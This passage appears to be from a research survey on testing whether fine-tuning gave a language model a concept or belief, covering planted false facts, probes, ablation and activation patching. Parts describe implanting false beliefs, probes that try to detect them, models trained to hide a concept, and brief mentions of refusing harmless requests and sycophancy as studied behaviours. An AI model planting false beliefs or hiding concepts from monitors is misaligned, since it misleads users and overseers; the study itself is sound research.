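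The gravity model is harder to interpret because it used its false law in physics problems but rejected it in a critique. The training seems to have added a second law of gravity without removing the first. The critique prompt also implies that the text contains an error, and a model that has both laws available can infer which claim is most likely to be wrong. A fairer test would include texts based on the true law and count how often the model calls that law an error. If it rejected both laws about equally often, the critique test would mostly be measuring how the model responds to being told that something is wrong.

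Longer or more rigorous reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's belief in planted facts. The researchers planted six false facts (two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff) in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked it to think for between 0 and 30 steps, to analyse the question with increasing rigour, or to imagine thinking for anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also tried forcing it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens. In all cases they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. One answer about cakes gave 350°F as the common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that, but newer models can reason productively for much longer.

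Resistance to challenge is a good sign for a planted falsehood, because the experimenter wants the model to keep asserting the claim. For a concept, the model should resist only when its answer is correct. If a user insists that the $2 million cancellation penalty is a sunk cost, the model should disagree, since the penalty is still to come. If the model has wrongly labelled the penalty a sunk cost and the user explains the mistake, it should change its answer. A team could run both kinds of challenge and count how often the final answer is correct. A model that never changes its answer would do well on the first kind but badly on the second.

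### When the claim is in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger use similar tests but try not to count a prompted model as believing a fact when it is only following its prompt. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on a fact without citing the prompt as the source, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it. In one comparison on 80 false facts, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in its prompt in 30% of responses, but its belief rate was only 8% because most of those responses cited the prompt.

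The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both find that an ordinary prompt produces a shallow belief, but Slocum and colleagues had to challenge the model to see this, while Sutradhar and Roger see it in how the model credits its source. A team can easily check every answer for a cited source without running a debate. The absence of a citation is weaker evidence than its presence, because a model may leave out where a claim came from.

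The newer paper's main contribution is a method for training a model to treat facts in its prompt much as if it had been trained on them. The researchers trained one model on documents about many false facts, always with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put facts there that the model had never trained on. On simple questions, the belief rate for these facts was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 other facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model came close to models trained on the individual facts, except for events after its cutoff.

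It did worse under pressure. One test used questions that assumed the truth. For example, with a prompt stating that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the researchers asked for the best ferry routes for seeing its skyline. In another test, they told the model twice that it was wrong, and counted the belief as held only if the model asserted the fact at the start and still did after both rebuttals. Models trained on the individual facts resisted better in both tests.

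Given this result, our tests of acquisition shouldn't include the dataset's definition or worked examples in the prompt. A model can use information from its prompt as if it had learned it in training, so a good score may only show that the model can follow a definition it was just given.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model directly for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. Its scores rose, and on some tests matched those of the models trained on individual facts. But they warn that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believes. A milder version of this problem arises when a team keeps revising its concept dataset until the model passes the same test. The test items gradually become part of the training process, so the team needs a second set of test items that nobody looks at until the end.

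### Plausible claims and missing answers

A high score is weak evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something if the starting model would have scored as high. Slocum and colleagues took newsworthy events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events didn't happen. They found that the starting model's answers already agreed with the false version much of the time. A model with no information about a surprising event will reasonably guess that it didn't happen.

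The same plausibility makes a fact easier to plant. The researchers gave the starting model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability predicted how well SDF would later work, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, so it explained about 60% of the variation between facts. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor. When a fact is easy to plant, it is therefore harder to tell how much of the success came from the training. The team will probably see something similar with its fifty concepts, and the highest final scores may belong to those the model mostly knew already.

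Missing answers can also distort the comparison between models. When asked about events after its cutoff, the untouched model refused about 50% of the time, and the fine-tuned models about 20%. The researchers calculated their scores from the remaining answers. Suppose each model gets 100 questions. The fine-tuned model answers 80, and 72 of those answers (90%) agree with the false fact. The untouched model answers 50, and 35 of those (70%) agree with it. The gain is 20 percentage points among the answers, but 37 points across all 100 questions, from 35% to 72%.

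Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first compares only the answers the models give, and the two models may answer different questions. The second counts a drop in refusals as part of the gain. If training on any recent news makes a model refuse less often, part of that drop is unrelated to the fact, and a control fine-tune would show how much.

Slocum and colleagues also discarded ambiguous responses, those that did not clearly fit either version. This is reasonable when the two versions exclude each other, as two oven temperatures do, but with concepts it can hide partial learning. A model that says an argument "may involve past costs to some extent" is probably less sure of the concept than one that labels it correctly, and dropping the answer makes the two look alike. Sutradhar and Roger instead calculate their rate over every pair of fact and question. They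 also show the judging model descriptions of both the true and the false world without saying which is which, to make it less likely to favour the true one. A team should report how many answers it dropped for each model, whatever rule it uses.

### Teachability

So far, the standard for having a concept has been agreement with a fact or with people's labels. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) needed a different standard in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, because they were looking for concepts that people may not have. AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its activations for directions that separated the line of play it chose from inferior ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They then tested whether each candidate was teachable,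 meaning that a weaker player who studies examples of it gets better at new examples.

The procedure goes as follows. For each candidate, the researchers collected chess positions that exemplify it, called prototypes, and randomly divided them into a training set and a test set. They needed a student that understood chess but lacked the concept, so they used saved versions of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. They measured how often a student and the finished program, the teacher, preferred the same move:

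overlap = (number of test positions where both prefer the same move) / (number of test positions)

The student was the latest saved version with an overlap below 0.2. The researchers trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each move on the training prototypes, then measured the overlap on the test prototypes, which were not used in its training.

A weak player will improve by copying a strong one on almost any positions, so the experiment needed a baseline equivalent to a control fine-tune. Another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's own games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. Human games were left out because their lower-quality play and unfamiliar positions would have made the comparison unfair.

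Students learned the concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the test positions at a level AlphaZero reached only after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. Choosing students by the 0.2 rule eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, so these results describe only the few that remained.

There is a complication, which is that studying the prototypes also improved the students' play on random positions, more than studying random positions did. Some of the benefit was therefore better chess in general. Testing both students on both kinds of position makes it possible to separate the two, as in this table with invented numbers:

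| Student trained on | Overlap on new prototypes | Overlap on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Random positions | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The prototypes add 0.25 on the concept and 0.10 on everything else, so 0.15 is specific to the concept. For the sunk cost dataset, the equivalent test compares the fine-tuned model with the control on sunk cost items and on unrelated reasoning problems. If the fine-tuned model beats the control by the same amount on both, the dataset has probably improved its general reasoning and taught it little about sunk costs.

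Schut and colleagues also taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. No grandmaster studied random positions as a control, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from learning to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The study's neural network experiments are much better controlled and are the better ones for a team to copy.

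The method also applies to language models, but it requires a student that lacks the concept. Every capable starting model may already have a concept as familiar as sunk costs, so the method is better suited to new or invented concepts.

### Concepts that don't show, and style that looks like a concept

A model may score low because of how a test is written, even if it has acquired the concept. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents in everyday language and found that the models did somewhat worse on certain tests, most clearly on one that used highly technical text. A mismatch in style between training and test could explain this, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. A team can check for this problem by asking the same questions in several formats, such as multiple choice, free text and a realistic task. If the model succeeds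 in one format and fails in another, the failure is evidence about how it uses the concept and shouldn't count as proof that the concept is absent.

A model may also recall an association in one direction only. After training on sentences that give a name and then a description, it may describe the thing when it sees the name but fail to produce the name from the description. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In the blenk example, the training sentence and the test sentence both start with the name, so the test can't detect the problem. A reverse test would describe an animal that barks and has four legs and ask which of the invented names fits it. The two directions should have separate scores because they matter in different situations. The model has to get from the name to the description when someone asks what a sunk cost is, and from the description to the concept when someone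 shows it a bad argument.

A similar mismatch can occur between images and text. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model built by joining a vision model to a language model can fail to recognise a concept that both parts know if the concept was missing from the paired images and text used to join them. The combined model would seem to have the concept in a text-only test but not in a picture-only test.

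The opposite error is to give a model credit for merely mentioning the concept. Models trained on many documents about one subject tend to bring it up elsewhere. One of the planted facts was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous backing from regulators. A model trained on this fact was asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and its answer included the claim that Relyvrio had reduced patients' decline by 37%. If a judge awards points whenever the target concept appears in an answer, a model with this habit will seem to apply the concept widely.

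Besides adding web text, Slocum and colleagues reduced the habit by starting each training document with a fixed marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. The model could then learn to raise the subject mainly after the marker. A team testing someone else's model can't change the training, but it can include tasks where the concept would be out of place. For example, it can ask the model to help a manager choose between two new projects on which no money has been spent yet. Any warning about sunk costs is then a false alarm. The more false alarms there are, the more of the model's success on the warehouse task may come from mentioning sunk costs regardless of the task.

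## Testing whether a concept can be read from activations

A model that warns about sunk costs in every business question may have learned the topic without learning to distinguish a sunk cost, such as four years already spent on a merger, from a cost that still depends on the decision, such as a $2 million cancellation penalty. Its answers may not show whether it has learned this distinction, because they also depend on the prompt's wording. A probe instead tests whether the distinction can be read from the model's activations.

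### Fitting a probe

The team runs each of its positives and negatives through the model and records the activation vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3-8B, this vector contains 4,096 numbers. The team then fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and turns the total into a probability:

probability that the concept is present = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

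Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights, and b is an offset. Fitting finds the values of w and b that make the training labels most probable. The team then measures the probe's accuracy or AUC on held-out items.

The vector at a token can only reflect the text up to that token, so many researchers use the vector at the last token. When Abdelwahab and colleagues did this for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation, accuracy was close to 50% before the first layer, where the vector represents the final token alone, and well above 50% in every later layer. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens worked better in most layers, at least on texts of a few sentences. For concepts that describe a reply, it may be best to use vectors from the beginning of the reply. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, used the first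 16 tokens of the assistant's reply, noting that compliance with a request is most apparent there.

Researchers usually try every layer because they don't know in advance which will work best. If they choose the layer by its score on the test items, that score is too high, because the best of 32 noisy layer scores is partly luck. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, chose the layer using only training prompts. His probes detect harmful requests, and he held out each type of prompt together with its lookalikes, so requests to kill a person and requests to kill a Python process were always on the same side of the split.

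Held-out items are essential because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can fit almost any labelling of 400 training texts perfectly, including a random one. *RAPTOR* (2026) notes that linear probes can be brittle when there are many dimensions and few examples, and addresses this by penalising large weights and tuning the penalty's strength on separate validation data.

### The same probe on three models

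A probe's AUC can serve as the score s_c in the acquisition formula. The team fits one probe to the fine-tuned model and another to the control, then subtracts the control's AUC from the fine-tuned model's. A third probe, on the starting model, shows how readable the concept was before fine-tuning. All three probes need the same items and the same number of labelled examples, layers tried and penalty settings. If the team tunes its probe carefully on the fine-tuned model but uses default settings on the control, the difference in AUC will reflect the extra tuning.

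Fine-tuning may do little to improve probe accuracy on familiar concepts. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studied a vision model fine-tuned to recognise individual animals. Probes could read an animal's sex and age from the model's activations, but they did about as well on the original model. In the study of ambition, probes reached 89% accuracy on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 92% on one with 8 billion, though neither model had special training on ambition. If the team's test gives similar numbers for sunk costs, the starting model's score will already be close to the maximum, and only harder near-misses can reveal an improvement.

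In an early comparison, von Rütte and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct, and their base models. Each concept had 512 examples, half with the concept and half without, split 75/25 into training and test sets. Truthfulness, appropriateness and quality were easier to read from activations after tuning, while humour and creativity were about as easy to read as before. The researchers expected this because chat training targets the first three concepts and not the other two.

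The study had no control fine-tune, and the chat models may have scored higher only because they had been trained on the conversation format. But training on the format should also have raised their scores for humour and creativity, so those two concepts serve as a rough substitute for a control. With only 128 test conversations and an accuracy near 85%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The models are also old, and the study's design is more useful than its numbers.

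It also gives a clear example of a concept that can be read from activations but has little effect on behaviour. The concept was appropriateness, defined as answering harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. The best probes detected it with about 90% accuracy in Llama-2-chat and 85% in Mistral-instruct, but Mistral-instruct complied with 89.1% of all the test requests, which included toxic ones, while Llama-2-chat complied with 48.4%.

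### Retraining the probe or transferring it

The calculation above fits a new probe to each model. A team can also fit one probe to the starting model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model, which tests whether the original direction still predicts the concept.

| Starting model's probe, applied to the fine-tuned model | New probe on the fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
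| Works as well as before | No better than new probes on the other two models | The concept was already readable and stayed where it was |
| Works worse than before | No better than new probes on the other two models | The representation moved, but training added nothing readable |
| Works as well as before | Better than new probes on the other two models | Training added information that the old direction misses |
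| Near chance, as it was before | Well above chance, while new probes on the other two models are near chance | The concept became readable through this training |

Only the new probes measure a gain. In the last row, the starting model's probe didn't work to begin with, so its failure on the fine-tuned model is uninformative. Transferring a probe in the opposite direction is more informative. If a probe fitted to the fine-tuned model also works on the starting model, the starting model already had the information, and its own probe may have missed it for lack of examples.

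Tsatsos measured how much a direction can rotate while a probe still works. He took four base models and two successors of each: a chat model and a model trained on 800,000 outputs selected using a stronger reasoning model. In each model, he computed the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. This direction rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors, but the base model's probe changed in AUC by only −0.011 to +0.027 when applied to the successors.

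The geometry explains part of this. If the line between two groups of points turns by an angle θ while the distance between them stays fixed, their separation along the old direction is cos θ times that distance, or 0.87 of it at 30°. In the models trained on reasoning outputs, the old probe still captured between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation.

A large rotation alone doesn't show that fine-tuning worked on the concept. Tsatsos checked this for the same models by building 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, and these rotated by comparable amounts. So a team that finds a 25° rotation in its sunk-cost direction should also measure the rotation for concepts it didn't teach.

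A third kind of transfer keeps the concept but changes the training and prompting conditions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models fine-tuned in the style of the game Taboo to keep a concept hidden. A probe had to identify which of five concepts a model was hiding, so chance accuracy was 20%. Probes fitted under one training protocol and one kind of prompt, such as asking for hints, remained accurate under others. The training had evidently left a trace of the concept that doesn't depend on one prompt. Such a trace doesn't show that the model has learned a rule for sorting new cases, which would have to be tested with a probe trained on near-misses.

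### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may achieve high accuracy by learning the task itself from whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "bridge" was assigned "adverb", every occurrence of "bridge" was labelled an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the label for each word.

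selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it could memorise nearly the whole random task, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of regularising such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Linear probes were the most selective, which makes them a sensible default.

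Comparing models by probe accuracy alone can be misleading. In the last row, an untrained network came within a point of ELMo on the real task, because a probe can recover the words from the network's activations and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Selectivity shows a bigger difference, but it can mislead too. ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity than its first only because its control score is lower. If a fine-tuned model's selectivity rises only because its control score falls, the model hasn't gained the concept.

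Control tasks designed for single words don't carry over directly to whole texts. In the part-of-speech experiment, the test set contained the same words as the training set, so a probe could score well by memorising their labels. Paragraphs don't repeat, so if the team gives each one a random label, nothing the probe memorises will help with new paragraphs, and it will score about 50% however powerful it is. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their probes on randomised labels, and accuracy fell to around 50%. They take this as evidence that their probes aren't learning the concepts themselves, but almost any probe would have given the same result. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, which makes this mistake easy to repeat.

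The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across texts. The team could take twenty settings, such as hospitals and football clubs, give each one a random label, and test the probe on new texts from the same settings. If the probe scores 0.90 on sunk costs and 0.70 on this task, its selectivity is the difference, 0.20.

A better control targets the shortcut the team suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. The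 real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. For sunk costs, the team could shuffle labels among the business texts and, separately, among the sports texts. If 80% of the business texts are positives but only 30% of the sports texts are, the control probe will beat guessing by detecting the subject, so the real probe has to score higher than the control probe.

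Selectivity also has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other results pointed the other way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The objection seems right to me only in part if put so strongly, since a representation that makes words easy to identify

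 does make random labels easier to learn, but something still has to memorise them. In practice, a team should compare selectivity between models only when it uses the same kind of probe on each.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, the message can be short.

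In the version that is easiest to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they retrain after every block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

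Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Suppose the team has 400 labelled texts, so that sending the labels without a probe would take 400 bits:

| Texts | Bits, starting model | Bits, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 45 | 20 |
| 101–200 | 60 | 20 |
| 201–400 | 30 | 20 |
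| Total | 185 | 110 |

By the last block, the two probes predict almost equally well (0.15 and 0.10 bits per text), so their final accuracies would be close. The totals differ because the probe on the fine-tuned model needed far fewer examples to predict well. This is evidence that the concept has become easier to read, provided that a control fine-tune doesn't show the same drop in total bits.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one, but the message lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors that feed into that layer, accuracy was higher on the random task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real task still had the shorter message (173 kilobits against 302). A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels, gave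 similar results. The message lengths were also stable across ten probe settings, so Voita and Titov didn't need to search for a selective probe.

### How much of the score is vocabulary?

Selectivity and description length don't show whether a probe detects a concept or the words that usually go with it. To distinguish the two, a team needs to test the probe on near-misses, which contain those words but not the concept, and compare it with a classifier that reads only the text. Tsatsos trained such a classifier on the same prompts as his probes. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On a second set, from sources that the probes had never trained on, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts in the second set that sounded harmful but weren't, so they had partly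 learned to detect harmful-sounding language.

The ambition probes may also be detecting vocabulary rather than ambition. The best full probe on the last token reached 92% accuracy, compared with 87% from averaged word vectors, so the model's own computation added perhaps 5 points on this test. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the activations to limit what the probe could learn. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 78% with 40 weights, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. A small probe can therefore be fairly accurate, but it could still be relying on vocabulary, since a few dozen weights may be enough to pick out ambitious-sounding words.

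Their experiment with stories is more convincing. For each concept, they used 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which the concept appeared only in the two sentences that joined the paragraphs. They applied the probe after every word. The last-token probe's average output rose above 0.5 during the sentences with the concept and fell below it afterwards. A probe on the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern, because the earlier sentences diluted the few relevant words. The published curve is averaged over all the stories and smoothed over ten words, so it doesn't give an error rate for a single story.

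### Truth probes on planted facts

Slocum and colleagues ran two probe experiments to measure the internal part of belief depth. Their standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activations at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday entities, such as whether Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a company or a plant. None of the questions concerned the planted facts. The probe also worked on other sets of simple statements.

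They then gave the model 40 questions about each planted fact, with one answer matching the planted version and one matching the original. A question counted as belief only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the original as false, which random classification would do a quarter of the time. Both SDF and prompting produced high rates of belief for most facts. The main exceptions were the egregious ones.

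The success of prompting is a reason for caution about the method. Prompted models often gave up the same claims in a debate, so the standard probe seems to detect what the model is treating as true in the current context, whether or not training has changed the model. Telling the models that they had been trained on something false lowered the probe's belief rate more for prompted models than for SDF models. The results were less clear on ordinary chat replies, because the probe often classified the false version as true even in the unmodified model.

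The second experiment was much stricter. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and also used 20 facts that they hadn't planted. They trained a probe at layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every subject. They call the probe adversarial because its training data include other planted falsehoods, correctly labelled as false. If planted falsehoods share anything that distinguishes them from true statements, the probe has a good chance of detecting it.

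It identified most of them but failed on all the events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five before it. The later events are weaker evidence of successful planting, because the untouched model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. The planted versions of the three earlier events contradict the model's original training data, so they appear to have displaced real knowledge.

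Slocum and colleagues describe the undetected facts as linearly indistinguishable from true ones. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that no direction learned from the other 59 subjects at that layer separates the two. A direction learned at another layer, or from more planted facts, might separate them.

### Why a detectable falsehood may still be believed

The probe's successes are just as easy to overinterpret, because it may be responding to the style of the synthetic documents or to how late in training the model was trained on them. To check for this, the researchers also planted true facts using the same pipeline. A probe that only detected recent synthetic material would have classified those facts as false too, lowering its accuracy. When the researchers left out the planted true facts, the probe caught more of the false events from before the cutoff, which suggests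 that synthetic material can be detected from the activations.

To see what the adversarial probe was using, the researchers decomposed a similar probe's direction into latents, which are learned directions that people can often interpret. Some latents responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as hoped. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal rather than surprising. The planted true facts may not control for this last group, because there is less reason for a document about a true fact to stress that the fact is surprising. To check this, one could plant some true facts using documents that present them as surprising, and some false facts using documents that present them matter-of-factly. If the probe then flags the true facts presented as surprising, it is detecting the style.

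Both experiments concern true or false statements, but concepts are neither true nor false. A team could adapt the second experiment by adding a sentence such as "This argument commits the sunk cost fallacy" after each test item. The sentence would be true after the merger item and false after the cancellation penalty item. The team would train a truth probe on such statements about 49 of its fifty concepts and test it on the fiftieth. A high score on the fine-tuned model and a low one on the control would suggest that training had taught the model when the concept applies. Because the added sentence names the concept, this test would not show whether the model uses it unprompted.

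## Testing whether the concept drives outputs and came from the data

A probe can show that the fine-tuned model's activations separate past costs from future ones, but not whether the model uses this difference when it gives advice or whether it learned it from the concept dataset. These two causal questions need separate experiments. Researchers test whether a representation affects the output by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. To test whether the dataset produced the representation, they have to change the training data or estimate the effect of changing it.

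### Removing a direction

Ablation removes part of the activations and leaves the rest alone. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each activation vector x with

x − (v · x) v

Every text then has a value of zero along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell sunk costs from other costs. The team could do this while the model answers the warehouse questions. If its advice starts to depend on the money already spent, the model was probably using the direction to ignore that money.

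A worse score could also mean that the ablation damaged the model in general. This risk grows when a concept lies along several directions, because a thorough ablation has to remove them all. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *Amnesic Probing*, which tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, uses grammatical properties such as part of speech. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

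| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

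A probe could tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. The researchers removed it only from the vectors that feed the final prediction, so an earlier layer may still have used it. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and the model could do almost nothing after losing 738 directions of any kind.

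Removing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back to the model as an extra input and retrained the last step. Word accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing part of speech could account for the loss. When they did the same with grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had also taken out other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two more precise ways to remove a property. One, mean projection, removes only the directions that separate the classes' average activations, which for a yes-or-no concept is a single direction.

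For the sunk cost dataset, the team should also run this test on the control fine-tune. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the right advice on 80% of warehouse problems, 62% after the team removes the sunk-cost information, and 78% after it removes random directions. About 16 points of the model's accuracy then depend on the sunk-cost information. If the control scores 60% in all three conditions, most of the 20-point gain from training depends on the representation that the probe found.

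### Patching between the two models

Patching replaces activations with ones from another run, whereas ablation only deletes them. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the usual version with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the second prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the value from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation contained enough information about the landmark to change the answer. The choice of prompts determines what the test isolates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the prompt's language.

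Researchers can study fine-tuning by swapping activations between models while keeping the prompt fixed. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this setup from the two-prompt version. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps activations one layer at a time and records the change in log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer). Our team could use "stop" and "finish" as the two answers to a warehouse problem.

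The directions that people find interpretable may not be the ones that affect a model's outputs most. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching a fine-tuned model's coordinates in a regular geometric pattern into the starting model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A set chosen this way can include anything that training changed, such as the answer format, so it doesn't identify a concept by itself.

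As a model processes text, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in a KV cache, and uses them to generate later tokens. Swapping caches makes one model generate its answer using the keys and values the other model computed from the prompt. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tested these swaps in both directions on 12 behaviours and three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

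| Fine-tuned model's cache gives the starting model the behaviour | Starting model's cache removes it from the fine-tuned model | Where the behaviour seems to arise | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In reading the prompt | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, sycophancy |
| Yes | No | In reading or in writing, each being enough | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| No | Yes | In reading and writing together | Misaligned answers in Qwen, if the swap leaves out the prompt's last token |
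| No | No | In writing the answer | Extracting records as JSON, turning spelling into pronunciation |

Conventions and attitudes mostly transferred, but skills mostly didn't. Loos and Eberle suggest that for conventions and attitudes, fine-tuning may act like steering that the model has learned to apply to its own prompt, activating something the starting model could already do. A successful patch is therefore ambiguous evidence of acquisition. If the fine-tuned model's cache makes the starting model label sunk costs correctly, the starting model may already have had the skill and lacked only the tendency to use it.

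Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as those that mark the end of the user's message. Patching only the words about money could miss this part of the effect. The results may also depend on the training method. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to rely less on their caches. For behaviours that arise while the model writes its response, it may help to swap weights instead of activations. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) does this at chosen tokens to locate facts learned in fine-tuning.

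### TCAV

A cheaper test uses gradients to estimate what a very small push along a concept's direction would do. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user supplies examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the model's own labels. In one case 30 pictures were enough. A linear classifier learns to separate these examples' activations from those of random images, and the concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to its boundary. For an input x, the sensitivity of class k (say, zebra) to the concept is

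S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer and h_k turns it into the logit for class k. S(x) is a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activation moves towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. This test ruled out "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras at one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a related test that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors.

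To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The share of wrong captions varied between networks. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the pictured object rather than the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

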